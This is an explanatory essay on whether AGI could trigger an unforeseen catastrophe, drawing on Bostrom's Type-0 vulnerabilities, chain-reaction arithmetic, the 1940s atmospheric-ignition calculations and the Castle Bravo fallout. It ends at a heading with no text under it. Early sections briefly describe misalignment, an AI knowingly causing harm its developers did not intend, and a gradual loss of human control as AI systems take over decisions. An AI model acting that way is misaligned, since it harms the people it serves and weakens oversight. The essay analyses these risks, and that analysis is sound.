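# Could an artificial general intelligence set off a catastrophe that nobody foresaw?

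## What an unforeseen catastrophe from AGI would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. An unforeseen catastrophe from AGI would be a large disaster that no person or AI intended or predicted, and that happened even though everyone involved in building or running the system expected an acceptable result. Physicists considered a risk of this kind in the 1940s, when they calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Much of the writing on the dangers of AGI concerns harm that somebody wants, either because a person uses the system to cause destruction or because the AI pursues a goal against its makers' wishes.

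Some people think AGI is already here. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

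The answer depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and measures them with tests that psychologists use on people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems tested by 2025 fail that standard because they combine wide knowledge with serious gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

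Many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. This conflates how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them, two scales that Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow set of tasks, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The risk of an accident depends less on whether a system is called AGI than on what it can do and what people let it do. A model that runs laboratory research, writes the software for its successors or operates equipment that millions of people rely on could cause an accident whether or not it would pass a test for AGI.

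### How large a disaster, and who meant it

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, offers a usable lower limit for a catastrophe. It defines "civilizational devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Both losses would be far larger than any in modern history. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by no more than roughly 15 per cent, most of which was recovered a few years later. Most accidents cited as precedents fell far short of this limit. They are useful evidence of how experts miss a hazard, but much weaker evidence of how bad the result can get.

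Intent is harder to define than size. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the two dangers that dominate the debate, an AGI whose goals conflict with ours and an obedient AGI used by people who want to do damage. In both cases, either the AGI or the people using it would cause the disaster deliberately. They argue that many current methods for making AI obedient plausibly raise the second risk.

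Shah and colleagues similarly sort risks into four areas by which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is a short series of outputs that causes harm without the AI knowing that it would. Structural risks build up over longer periods as many people, organizations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. An unforeseen catastrophe would usually be a mistake or a structural failure.

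"Usually" is needed because Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly. An AI "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies anywhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. A mistake has a cause outside the system and its training. In their example, an AI tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not said so. A harmful habit that training put into a model therefore counts as misalignment, even if neither the model nor its makers had noticed it. Such cases still count as unforeseen here, because nobody foresaw the harm.

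Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they leave it out of their safety plan. They argue that standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that defences that hold against an adversary should also hold against a blunder. This argument is less persuasive for a hazard nobody has seen than for power stations, where engineers can learn from a long record of failures. Nobody knows which defence to build against an unseen hazard. Even Shah and colleagues think it very likely that they would miss some major problem if AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. Their plan relies on AI improving in smaller steps, which give developers a chance to find their errors.

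### Three routes to an unforeseen disaster

**AI finds or triggers a physical hazard.** An AI doing original research may produce something destructive without recognizing it. Shah and colleagues imagine someone asking an AI for a new compound, which turns out to behave like "ice-nine", the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches into more ice-nine. Their less fanciful example is "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life and which immune systems might therefore fail to recognize. Scientists have already published warnings about mirror life. They suggest that without those warnings, an AI might have developed it without understanding the danger.

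The main safeguard that Shah and colleagues propose against misalignment is to give human overseers access to everything the AI knows about its own output, so that they can ask, for instance, about a plan's side effects. This would not help here, because the AI cannot tell them about side effects it does not know about.

**AI development is itself the runaway process.** A runaway process produces more of itself, so it grows until something outside it stops it. AI research that speeds itself up would be one, because automated research yields more and better AI systems, which automate more research. Researchers have foreseen this loop in outline, but they could still be wrong about its pace or results. The faster it ran, the less time anyone would have to notice and react.

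**AI's ordinary actions have large effects that nobody predicted.** In this case, the AI does the job people gave it and discovers nothing new. An AI that runs a power grid may lack the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, and so overload the line and burn it out. A hospital AI with access only to digital records may miss a key fact that staff passed on by word of mouth. When an AI splits a large task into nested subtasks, the process working on one subtask may lack the goals and constraints that govern the whole task. Such an error would become a catastrophe only if it spread from system to system or if many copies of the same AI made it at once. The slow version is a structural risk, in which AI systems take over more and more political and economic decisions. Each handover looks sensible, but people gradually lose overall control.

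The routes can also combine. Faster research, for example, produces more new substances and devices per year, which makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous.

### Type-0 vulnerabilities

Bostrom's paper describes a risk closely related to the physical route. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

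One kind of black ball that Bostrom describes, the Type-0 vulnerability, is a technology with a hidden risk, such that the default result of discovering it is "inadvertent civilizational devastation". He illustrates it with a scenario he calls "surprising strangelets". Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary atoms, and a strangelet is a small lump of it. In the scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process in which strange matter converts ordinary matter into more strange matter until it has destroyed the planet. Bostrom does not expect this to happen. Physicists have analyzed the risk and found it negligible, and he thinks a hidden flaw in their analysis is much more likely than the disaster happening despite a correct one.

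A disaster is "inadvertent" in the strict sense used here if nobody wanted it and the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated properly with everyone else, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. Suppose that scientists had put the chance of a bomb igniting the air at 1 per cent, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the matter. They might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Germany would build one first. If the air had ignited, Bostrom would class the disaster, at least in part, as a failure of coordination.

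A Type-0 vulnerability can lead to catastrophe without ill will or bad incentives. A Type-1 vulnerability requires someone who wants mass destruction and can easily cause it. In Type-2a, powerful actors have a reason to cause or risk enormous harm, and in Type-2b, a great many actors have a reason to cause slight harms that add up.

Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence as Type-2a in a footnote, since a leading developer might launch an unsafe system rather than fall behind a more reckless rival. If that developer knows of the danger and launches anyway, the outcome is not fully unforeseen. But a race can still produce an unforeseen disaster by cutting short the study that would have revealed a hazard. Bostrom admits that the strangelet example also involves competition, because nations compete for prestige when they fund particle physics.

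The word "default" also makes Type-0 a hard category to qualify for. A technology that causes a catastrophe once in a thousand uses, through a rare combination of errors, might not qualify, and much of what could go wrong with AI is closer to this case.

### Thresholds and the multiplication factor

Ice-nine in an ocean, strange matter in a planet and AI research that feeds on its own results share some simple arithmetic. Let *k*, the multiplication factor, be the average number of new events that each event causes. In an epidemic the event is an infection; in a nuclear chain reaction it is the splitting of an atom. One starting event causes *k* events in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. If *k* stays below 1, the generations shrink and the average total is

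1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.99, this gives 100 events. Above the threshold of *k* = 1, the process gains more than it loses in each generation and can sustain itself. At *k* = 1.1, the hundredth generation alone has about 13,800 events on average.

| *k* | Average events in generation 10 | Average events in generation 100 | Average total from one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | almost 0 | 2 |
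| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 13,800 | no limit |

A process just below its threshold can look harmless because every chain of events ends by itself. Early on, it is also hard to distinguish from a process just above the threshold. If each event triggers an average of 0.99 further events in one process and 1.01 in another, their tenth generations differ by only about a fifth of an event on average, but the first process will die out and the second can grow without limit.

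Chance makes the difference even harder to see. Suppose the number of new events each event causes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent rare events do. At *k* = 0.99, about half of all starting events then lead to at most one more, and a few very long chains account for most of the average of 100. Someone who watched a handful of chains would probably see nothing remarkable. Even at *k* = 1.1, above the threshold, a chain from a single starting event still dies out about 82 per cent of the time. Five independent chains would all die out about 38 per cent of the time, so seeing that happen is weak evidence that a process is safe.

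The value of *k* varies with conditions such as the density of the fuel, the number of connected machines or the speed at which people respond, and a gradual change in any of these can push a process past the threshold. Bostrom imagines a version of global warming like this, in which greenhouse gases accumulate for a long time with little visible harm before temperatures shoot up.

Shah and colleagues are less worried about thresholds, at least in the abilities of AI models. They consider threshold effects the best argument for expecting sudden jumps in ability, but note that many fields have thresholds and discontinuous progress is still rare. For example, getting a model to write out its reasoning beats simpler methods only once the model is large enough, but average performance with that technique rises smoothly with size. This is decent evidence about abilities, but it doesn't apply to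 processes that an AI might set off, because a smooth rise in *k* can change their outcome abruptly. If *k* rises gradually from 0.99 to 1.01, the expected total goes from 100 to having no limit.

The formula sets no limit because it holds *k* constant. In reality, *k* falls as the process uses up what it needs to continue, as when a fire runs out of forest or an epidemic runs out of people to infect.

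### What to ask of each case

Each precedent, from the atomic bomb to modern software failures, helps answer at least one of three questions: is there a mechanism that could cause a catastrophe, can anyone put an upper limit on the damage, and can anyone test the mechanism?

A mechanism is a series of steps by which one event causes others like it, and a reason why losses would not stop the series. Physicists can examine the strangelet scenario step by step because it has a mechanism. It is hard to know what would count for or against a general fear that AGI will do something terrible, because that fear doesn't include one. But in a Type-0 case nobody has spotted the mechanism, so failing to find one is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

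The upper limit on how far a process can spread depends on what it needs in order to spread. A failure that travels only along power lines can't go beyond the grid, while an organism that copies itself in the open could spread through the whole biosphere. A firm upper limit can be more useful than a good estimate of *k*, because it still holds if the estimate is wrong.

Testing is easiest when *k* is the same at every scale, because researchers can then learn from a small, cheap trial what would happen in a large one. If *k* rises with scale, small trials measure it only on the safe side of the threshold, and researchers have to rely on theory beyond that point.

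## The 1940s calculation on whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the air had a specific mechanism in mind, so they could calculate whether it would work. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Light nuclei instead release energy when they fuse. But all nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at enormous speed, as they do in extremely hot matter. If a bomb made the surrounding air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and their fusion made the next layer of air just as hot, a nuclear reaction, rather than ordinary chemical burning, would spread through the atmosphere until it ran out of nitrogen.

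### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

The idea grew out of early plans for a hydrogen bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi suggested to his fellow physicist Edward Teller in 1941 that a fission explosion could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In July 1942 Teller joined a small group of theorists under J. Robert Oppenheimer in Berkeley, California, that included Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller asked there whether a bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the air. Two nitrogen nuclei in the air could turn into oxygen and carbon and release a lot of energy.

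Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton recalled in his memoirs that they thought more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite.

Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He told Horgan that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said, "I didn't believe it from the first minute." But Teller told the interview archive Web of Stories that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory.

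That laboratory opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943, and Teller assigned Konopinski to the problem. Early in the project, the theorists calculated that even at a temperature far higher than a bomb could produce, the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60.

The first atomic bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, in the test code-named Trinity. Beforehand, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether it would set the atmosphere on fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, had heard the jokes. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe told Horgan that the thought never crossed his mind. He was worried that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

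### What the physicists knew before the test

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is the report that people usually quote. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. Popular accounts often get this order wrong. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), for example, dates Teller and Konopinski's report to some six months before Trinity.

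The same article describes the feared reaction as hydrogen fusing into helium, but Bethe and Teller both remembered nitrogen as the main worry. Teller told Web of Stories that the ocean was never a serious candidate, because its few heavy hydrogen nuclei are so far apart that the heat would disperse before they could start a reaction.

Physicists had certainly done calculations before the test. Bethe made his estimate in 1942, Konopinski continued the work at Los Alamos, and later documents refer to an unpublished report that he and Teller wrote in 1943. Bethe insisted to Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity. So the physicists had reached their conclusion before the test, but the full surviving argument, LA-602, was written afterward, and we can't tell from it exactly which numbers they had in July 1945.

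It is harder to tell how confident the physicists were. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so it suited him to present the earlier test as the riskier one. But his letter suggests that at least one of the people who did the calculation thought it left some uncertainty.

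A letter may have prompted the 1946 write-up, LA-602. That March, before a planned underwater test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the danger of igniting the sea. Bridgman specialized in high-pressure physics and admitted that he knew little about nuclei. He wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". The letter reached General Leslie Groves, who headed the bomb project. The timing fits, but there is no direct evidence that the letter led to the report.

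### How much energy nitrogen fusion could supply

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. When this factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they deliberately chose one that exaggerated the danger.

They gave both energies and temperatures in MeV (millions of electronvolts), as nuclear physicists commonly do. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees.

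They judged collisions between two nitrogen nuclei to be the most dangerous reaction. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and the nuclei of oxygen, carbon and the rare gases are much more stable, so they would release less energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The reaction that Bethe remembered, which makes oxygen and carbon, releases about 10.5 MeV. Another makes magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV by the report's figures. The calculation used 17.7 MeV for every reaction. The two nuclei could release still more by merging completely into silicon, but this rarely happens, and the energy would leave as gamma rays that do little to heat the air.

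The calculation also required the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for collisions between nitrogen nuclei, so the calculation used their geometric size, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and assumed that every collision within that area caused a reaction.

These assumptions are enough to work out the heating rate. At a temperature of 10 MeV, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, or 6 per cent of the speed of light. Each cubic centimetre of air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei. The number of reactions that each nucleus undergoes per second is the density times the cross section times the speed:

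(4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 150,000

Each reaction uses up two nuclei, so each nucleus accounts for half of the 17.7 MeV. The gain is therefore about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for every nitrogen nucleus.

This assumes that the cross section stays at 2 barns however slow the collision. The paper's more realistic version applies the full 2 barns only to collisions energetic enough to overcome the electrical repulsion between the nuclei, a barrier of roughly 8.5 MeV. Slower nuclei can still react by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle occasionally passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, but the chance drops steeply as the energy falls. The share of collisions that clear the barrier rises steeply with temperature, from about 0.2 per cent in a gas at 1 MeV to 23 per cent at 3 MeV and 79 per cent at 10 MeV.

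The authors then checked whether the debris of one reaction could add much by striking more nitrogen. Experimenters had already measured how readily neutrons and alpha particles react with nitrogen. Even at its peaks, the cross section was only about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of the value they had assumed for the main reaction. The authors concluded that these extra reactions would make no significant difference.

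### How the air would lose its heat

At these temperatures, air is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their nuclei. Fusion products pass energy quickly to other nuclei, which have similar masses, and more slowly to the much lighter electrons. The electrons soon lose this energy because they emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the hot air is so transparent that the X-rays escape. This radiation is called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation".

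The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. With the nuclei at 10 MeV, the electrons reach only about 0.3 MeV. Even so, they radiate roughly 2 MeV per microsecond for every nitrogen nucleus, which is more than fusion can replace.

In air at lower temperatures, the losses are thousands of times greater than the gains. The safety factor falls quickly as more collisions clear the barrier, reaching its lowest value, about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV. At that point, the air would radiate 1.6 MeV for every 1 MeV that fusion supplied. Most collisions by then clear the barrier, and extra heat no longer makes fusion much more likely. The report's summary calls the falling safety factor the only "disquieting feature" of the result.

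The early Los Alamos work gave a safety factor of 60 at a temperature of 3 MeV. Under the 1946 assumptions, the factor at that temperature could not be above about 13, because energy gains would be at least 0.16 MeV per microsecond for each nitrogen nucleus and losses would be no more than the roughly 2 MeV at the higher temperature. Either the earlier figure came from different assumptions or it was wrong.

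The density of the air hardly affects the safety factor. Fusion and bremsstrahlung both depend on two particles meeting, so both rates rise in the same proportion in denser air. The safety factor could therefore be described in terms of temperature alone.

Trapping the radiation would not keep the reaction going, even though the actual Trinity fireball was opaque, as Wiescher and Langanke note, and held its heat in. At high temperatures, radiation itself takes an enormous amount of energy to heat. If all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air fused at 17.7 MeV per reaction and none of the energy got out, it would release about 5.7 × 10¹³ joules. That would heat the air and the radiation in it to only about 17 million degrees. A temperature of 10 MeV is some 7,000 times higher.

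The authors also identified a second way for the air to lose heat, which grows with the burning region. X-rays leaving a large hot region would collide with fast electrons and carry off some of their energy, a process called inverse Compton scattering. A low-energy X-ray travels about 40 metres through air between such collisions, so in a region much larger than that, most X-rays would take energy from the electrons before escaping. The authors calculated that this would put out the reaction within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. The reaction would therefore become harder to sustain as it spread, whereas many runaway processes grow more easily at larger sizes. A larger lump of uranium, for example, loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

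### The energy needed to start it

A bomb would also have to heat enough air for the reaction to sustain itself. In a small pocket of hot air, the fusion products would fly out before they gave up their energy, and the pocket would cool. When two nitrogen nuclei produce magnesium and an alpha particle, the alpha particle takes about 15 of the 17.7 MeV released. By the 1940s estimate, it would travel 57 metres through the hot air before passing this energy on. The smallest region that could keep itself hot would therefore be a sphere about 57 metres in radius.

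Such a sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the average nucleus has one and a half times that energy, or 15 MeV, so the nuclei together have 6 × 10³² MeV. The cooler electrons, at a little over half an MeV each, add about 1.5 × 10³² MeV. The total is 7.5 × 10³² MeV, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, equivalent to about 29,000 megatons of TNT.

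The Trinity bomb released about 20 kilotons. Heating the sphere would take 1.4 million such bombs, even if all their energy went into the air's particles. The paper expressed this as 1.5 million kilograms of fission fuel with every atom split. But a fission bomb puts nearly all its energy into radiation, and the paper estimated that at most 1 per cent could go towards reaching the required temperature. On that basis, it would take about 140 million Trinity bombs.

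The reaction that makes oxygen and carbon would need a much smaller sphere. These nuclei have more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so the radius could be as little as 7 metres.

| | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Multiple of Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded, 1961 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 7-metre sphere at 10 MeV, no energy wasted | 53 | 2,700 |
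| 7-metre sphere, 1 per cent of energy useful | 5,300 | 270,000 |
| 57-metre sphere at 10 MeV, no energy wasted | 29,000 | 1.4 million |
| 57-metre sphere, 1 per cent of energy useful | 2.9 million | 140 million |

No real bomb could put all its energy into the air in a 7-metre sphere, although the figure for that sphere is close to the yield of the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba. Tsar Bomba weighed about 27 tonnes and the air in such a sphere weighs less than 2 tonnes, so most of the energy that stayed in matter would have heated the bomb's own debris. Even if the energy had all gone into the air, the reaction would have died out. It releases only 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7.

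Size was therefore a far more secure barrier for Trinity than for the bombs that Teller hoped to build. LA-602 acknowledges that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of equal energy, because burning deuterium loses less of its energy to radiation. For very large bombs, its argument against ignition relies on the radiation losses and on Compton scattering.

### Why further work was "highly desirable"

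The report states its conclusion less confidently on its last page than in its summary. The last page says it would be "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and even less reasonable to expect it to spread without limit. But it leaves open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way that the report had not analysed. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

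They also pointed out that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide, because of the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination. Fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres would release about 1.5 million megatons, as much as 30,000 Tsar Bombas.

Physicists did the missing experiments in the early 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke describe how Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who did the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. The accelerator could test the most uncertain part of the argument a few nuclei at a time, with no risk of starting a chain reaction.

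Fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. Later measurements suggest that the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei never exceeds about 1 barn, half the value in the report, which doubles the lowest safety factor to about 3.2. Energy gains would have equalled losses only if the cross section had been about 3.2 barns, well above the report's already exaggerated value.

The later tests of larger bombs also left the atmosphere intact, but by themselves they were weaker evidence, since each showed only that a bomb of that size would not ignite the air. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published a more general calculation, which found that no explosion could start a self-spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. They also calculated that a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans if the water contained twenty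 times as much deuterium as it does.

LA-602 missed an effect of the bomb tests. Wiescher and Langanke note that neutrons from the explosions turned nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a long-lived radioactive form of carbon, and that by the 1960s the tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. This reaction could not sustain itself, because it uses up a neutron without producing another. LA-602 examined whether any reaction could sustain itself, so its authors had little reason to ask what else the neutrons would do.

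### Three in a million, or no chance at all

The best-known number in this story, which people often retell in debates about AI, is three in a million. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959 after an interview with Compton, and it does not appear in the 1946 report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his most dramatic remark, that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller.

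When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived Buck's account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan that Compton kept worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

The physicist Adrian Kent looked into the discrepancy for a 2003 paper. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues for far stricter limits on acceptable risk. Kent found nothing in LA-602 that could yield a probability. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe answered that the analysis was definitive and allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities, since no plausible bomb could produce the conditions needed to ignite the air. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure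 "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

Still, Bethe's explanation that Buck misunderstood is hard to accept in full. Buck's article portrayed Compton as gambling with the survival of humanity, yet as far as Kent could discover, he never corrected it before his death in 1962. Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported. If so, Compton believed that a risk of about that size was worth taking to get the bomb, whether or not anyone had calculated it.

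Late in life, Teller also put numbers on the risk. He told Web of Stories that the Oak Ridge measurements and Wood's calculations had moved the physicists from an assurance of "one in a million" to "none at all", or one in many trillions. The physics of the air had not changed in the meantime, so the first figure, if it meant anything, was the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. There is no record that any of them tried to calculate that chance before the test.

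## The Castle Bravo test and hazards that nobody looked for

The physicists were right that the air would not ignite, but less than nine years after Trinity the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of one of its bombs. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons, still the largest of any American nuclear test. The designers had predicted five to six megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, or six to seven according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

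Most of the harm from the Castle Bravo test came from a mistaken forecast of where the radioactive debris would fall. People often cite the test as a case of experts missing a danger hidden in nature, but recent calculations contradict the usual explanation, that the designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

### The lithium-7 explanation

Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which the bomb makes from its lithium as it explodes. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of lithium-6, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium. About 40 per cent of Bravo's lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, the more common form, which the designers supposedly expected to stay inert.

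A fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium, helium and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. Fusion of deuterium with tritium releases neutrons of about 14 MeV. At that energy, a lithium-7 nucleus is roughly ten times as likely as a lithium-6 nucleus to produce tritium.

Harold Agnew, who managed the project for the next bomb in the series and later directed Los Alamos, gave the usual explanation in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Harold Agnew's Interview (1994)*. He said the group measuring lithium missed the reaction entirely because they looked for the tracks of recoiling protons in photographic emulsions, which could not reveal low-energy reactions.

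Two Los Alamos scientists, Bates and Chadwick, agree in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024) that physicists knew little about the reaction at the time. One of the first published estimates of its cross section came out on the day of the test and was 0.05 barns, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July the laboratory's estimate was 0.325 barns, close to the modern value of 0.302.

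But Bates and Chadwick say the usual explanation, that lithium-7 accounts for Bravo's yield, is false. Modern Los Alamos computer codes show that lithium-7 added little, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how they treated materials under extreme heat and pressure, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

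Other tests in the same series also cast doubt on the lithium-7 story.

| Test | Lithium-7 in the fuel's lithium | Forecast before Bravo (megatons) | Actual yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 60% | 6 | 15 |
| Romeo | 92.5% | 4 | 11 |
| Union | 5% | 3–4 | 6.9 |

Union contained hardly any lithium-7, yet its yield was about twice the forecast, so something else must have been wrong with that calculation. Romeo, which used natural lithium, fits the traditional lithium-7 explanation better, but a flaw common to all three forecasts would also explain its yield.

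### What the fallout forecast left out

*Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), attributes the harm to people mainly to the fallout forecast, not to the unexpected yield. In 1952 the United States had tested a 10.4-megaton bomb, Ivy Mike, and could afterwards account for only about 5 per cent of its debris. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere, where it would spread around the world and lose much of its radioactivity before it came down.

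The forecasters therefore treated Bravo's debris as coming from a column 24 kilometres wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. They knew their data were poor, so they added three margins of safety. They assumed significant fallout would last 12 hours, although experience suggested six. They counted particles as small as 70 micrometres across, instead of stopping at 100, which doubled the area they treated as dangerous. They also allowed for the debris to spread at a wider angle as it drifted. The inhabited islands were safe according to this forecast.

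But most of the fallout came from the head of the mushroom cloud, which had spread about 160 kilometres wide in the stratosphere. The bomb had stood on a coral reef, and the fireball had sucked up some ten million tons of pulverized coral. Grains up to half a millimetre across quickly fell back to Earth. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 180 kilometres away.

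In July 1953, one scientist reported possible fallout from the top of Mike's cloud. The planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to land and would no longer be dangerous by then, so they regarded the matter as mostly academic.

The inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if Bravo had performed as designed. The Union test had less than half of Bravo's yield, but its cloud was 72 kilometres wide after ten minutes and still growing. Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the government's explanation at the time, that the wind had shifted, because the winds differed little from the forecast.

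The planners had prepared much better for a large explosion than for fallout. Eleven days before the test, the designers told them that the yield could conceivably reach 15 megatons. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had assumed an even higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft should stay, and this may have prevented immediate deaths. He didn't need to know why the yield might be so high to choose that distance. The planners had no comparable upper limit for the fallout.

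About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Only 236 of them were evacuated, along with 28 American servicemen, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. The evacuation of Rongelap and Utirik did not begin until two days after the test. People from Rongelap suffered severe health effects, and some islands remained uninhabitable for years.

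The fallout also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru* (Lucky Dragon No. 5), which was 23 kilometres outside the zone the United States had closed to shipping. One crew member, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have made worse. The worldwide outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

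### Why checking the arithmetic would not have helped

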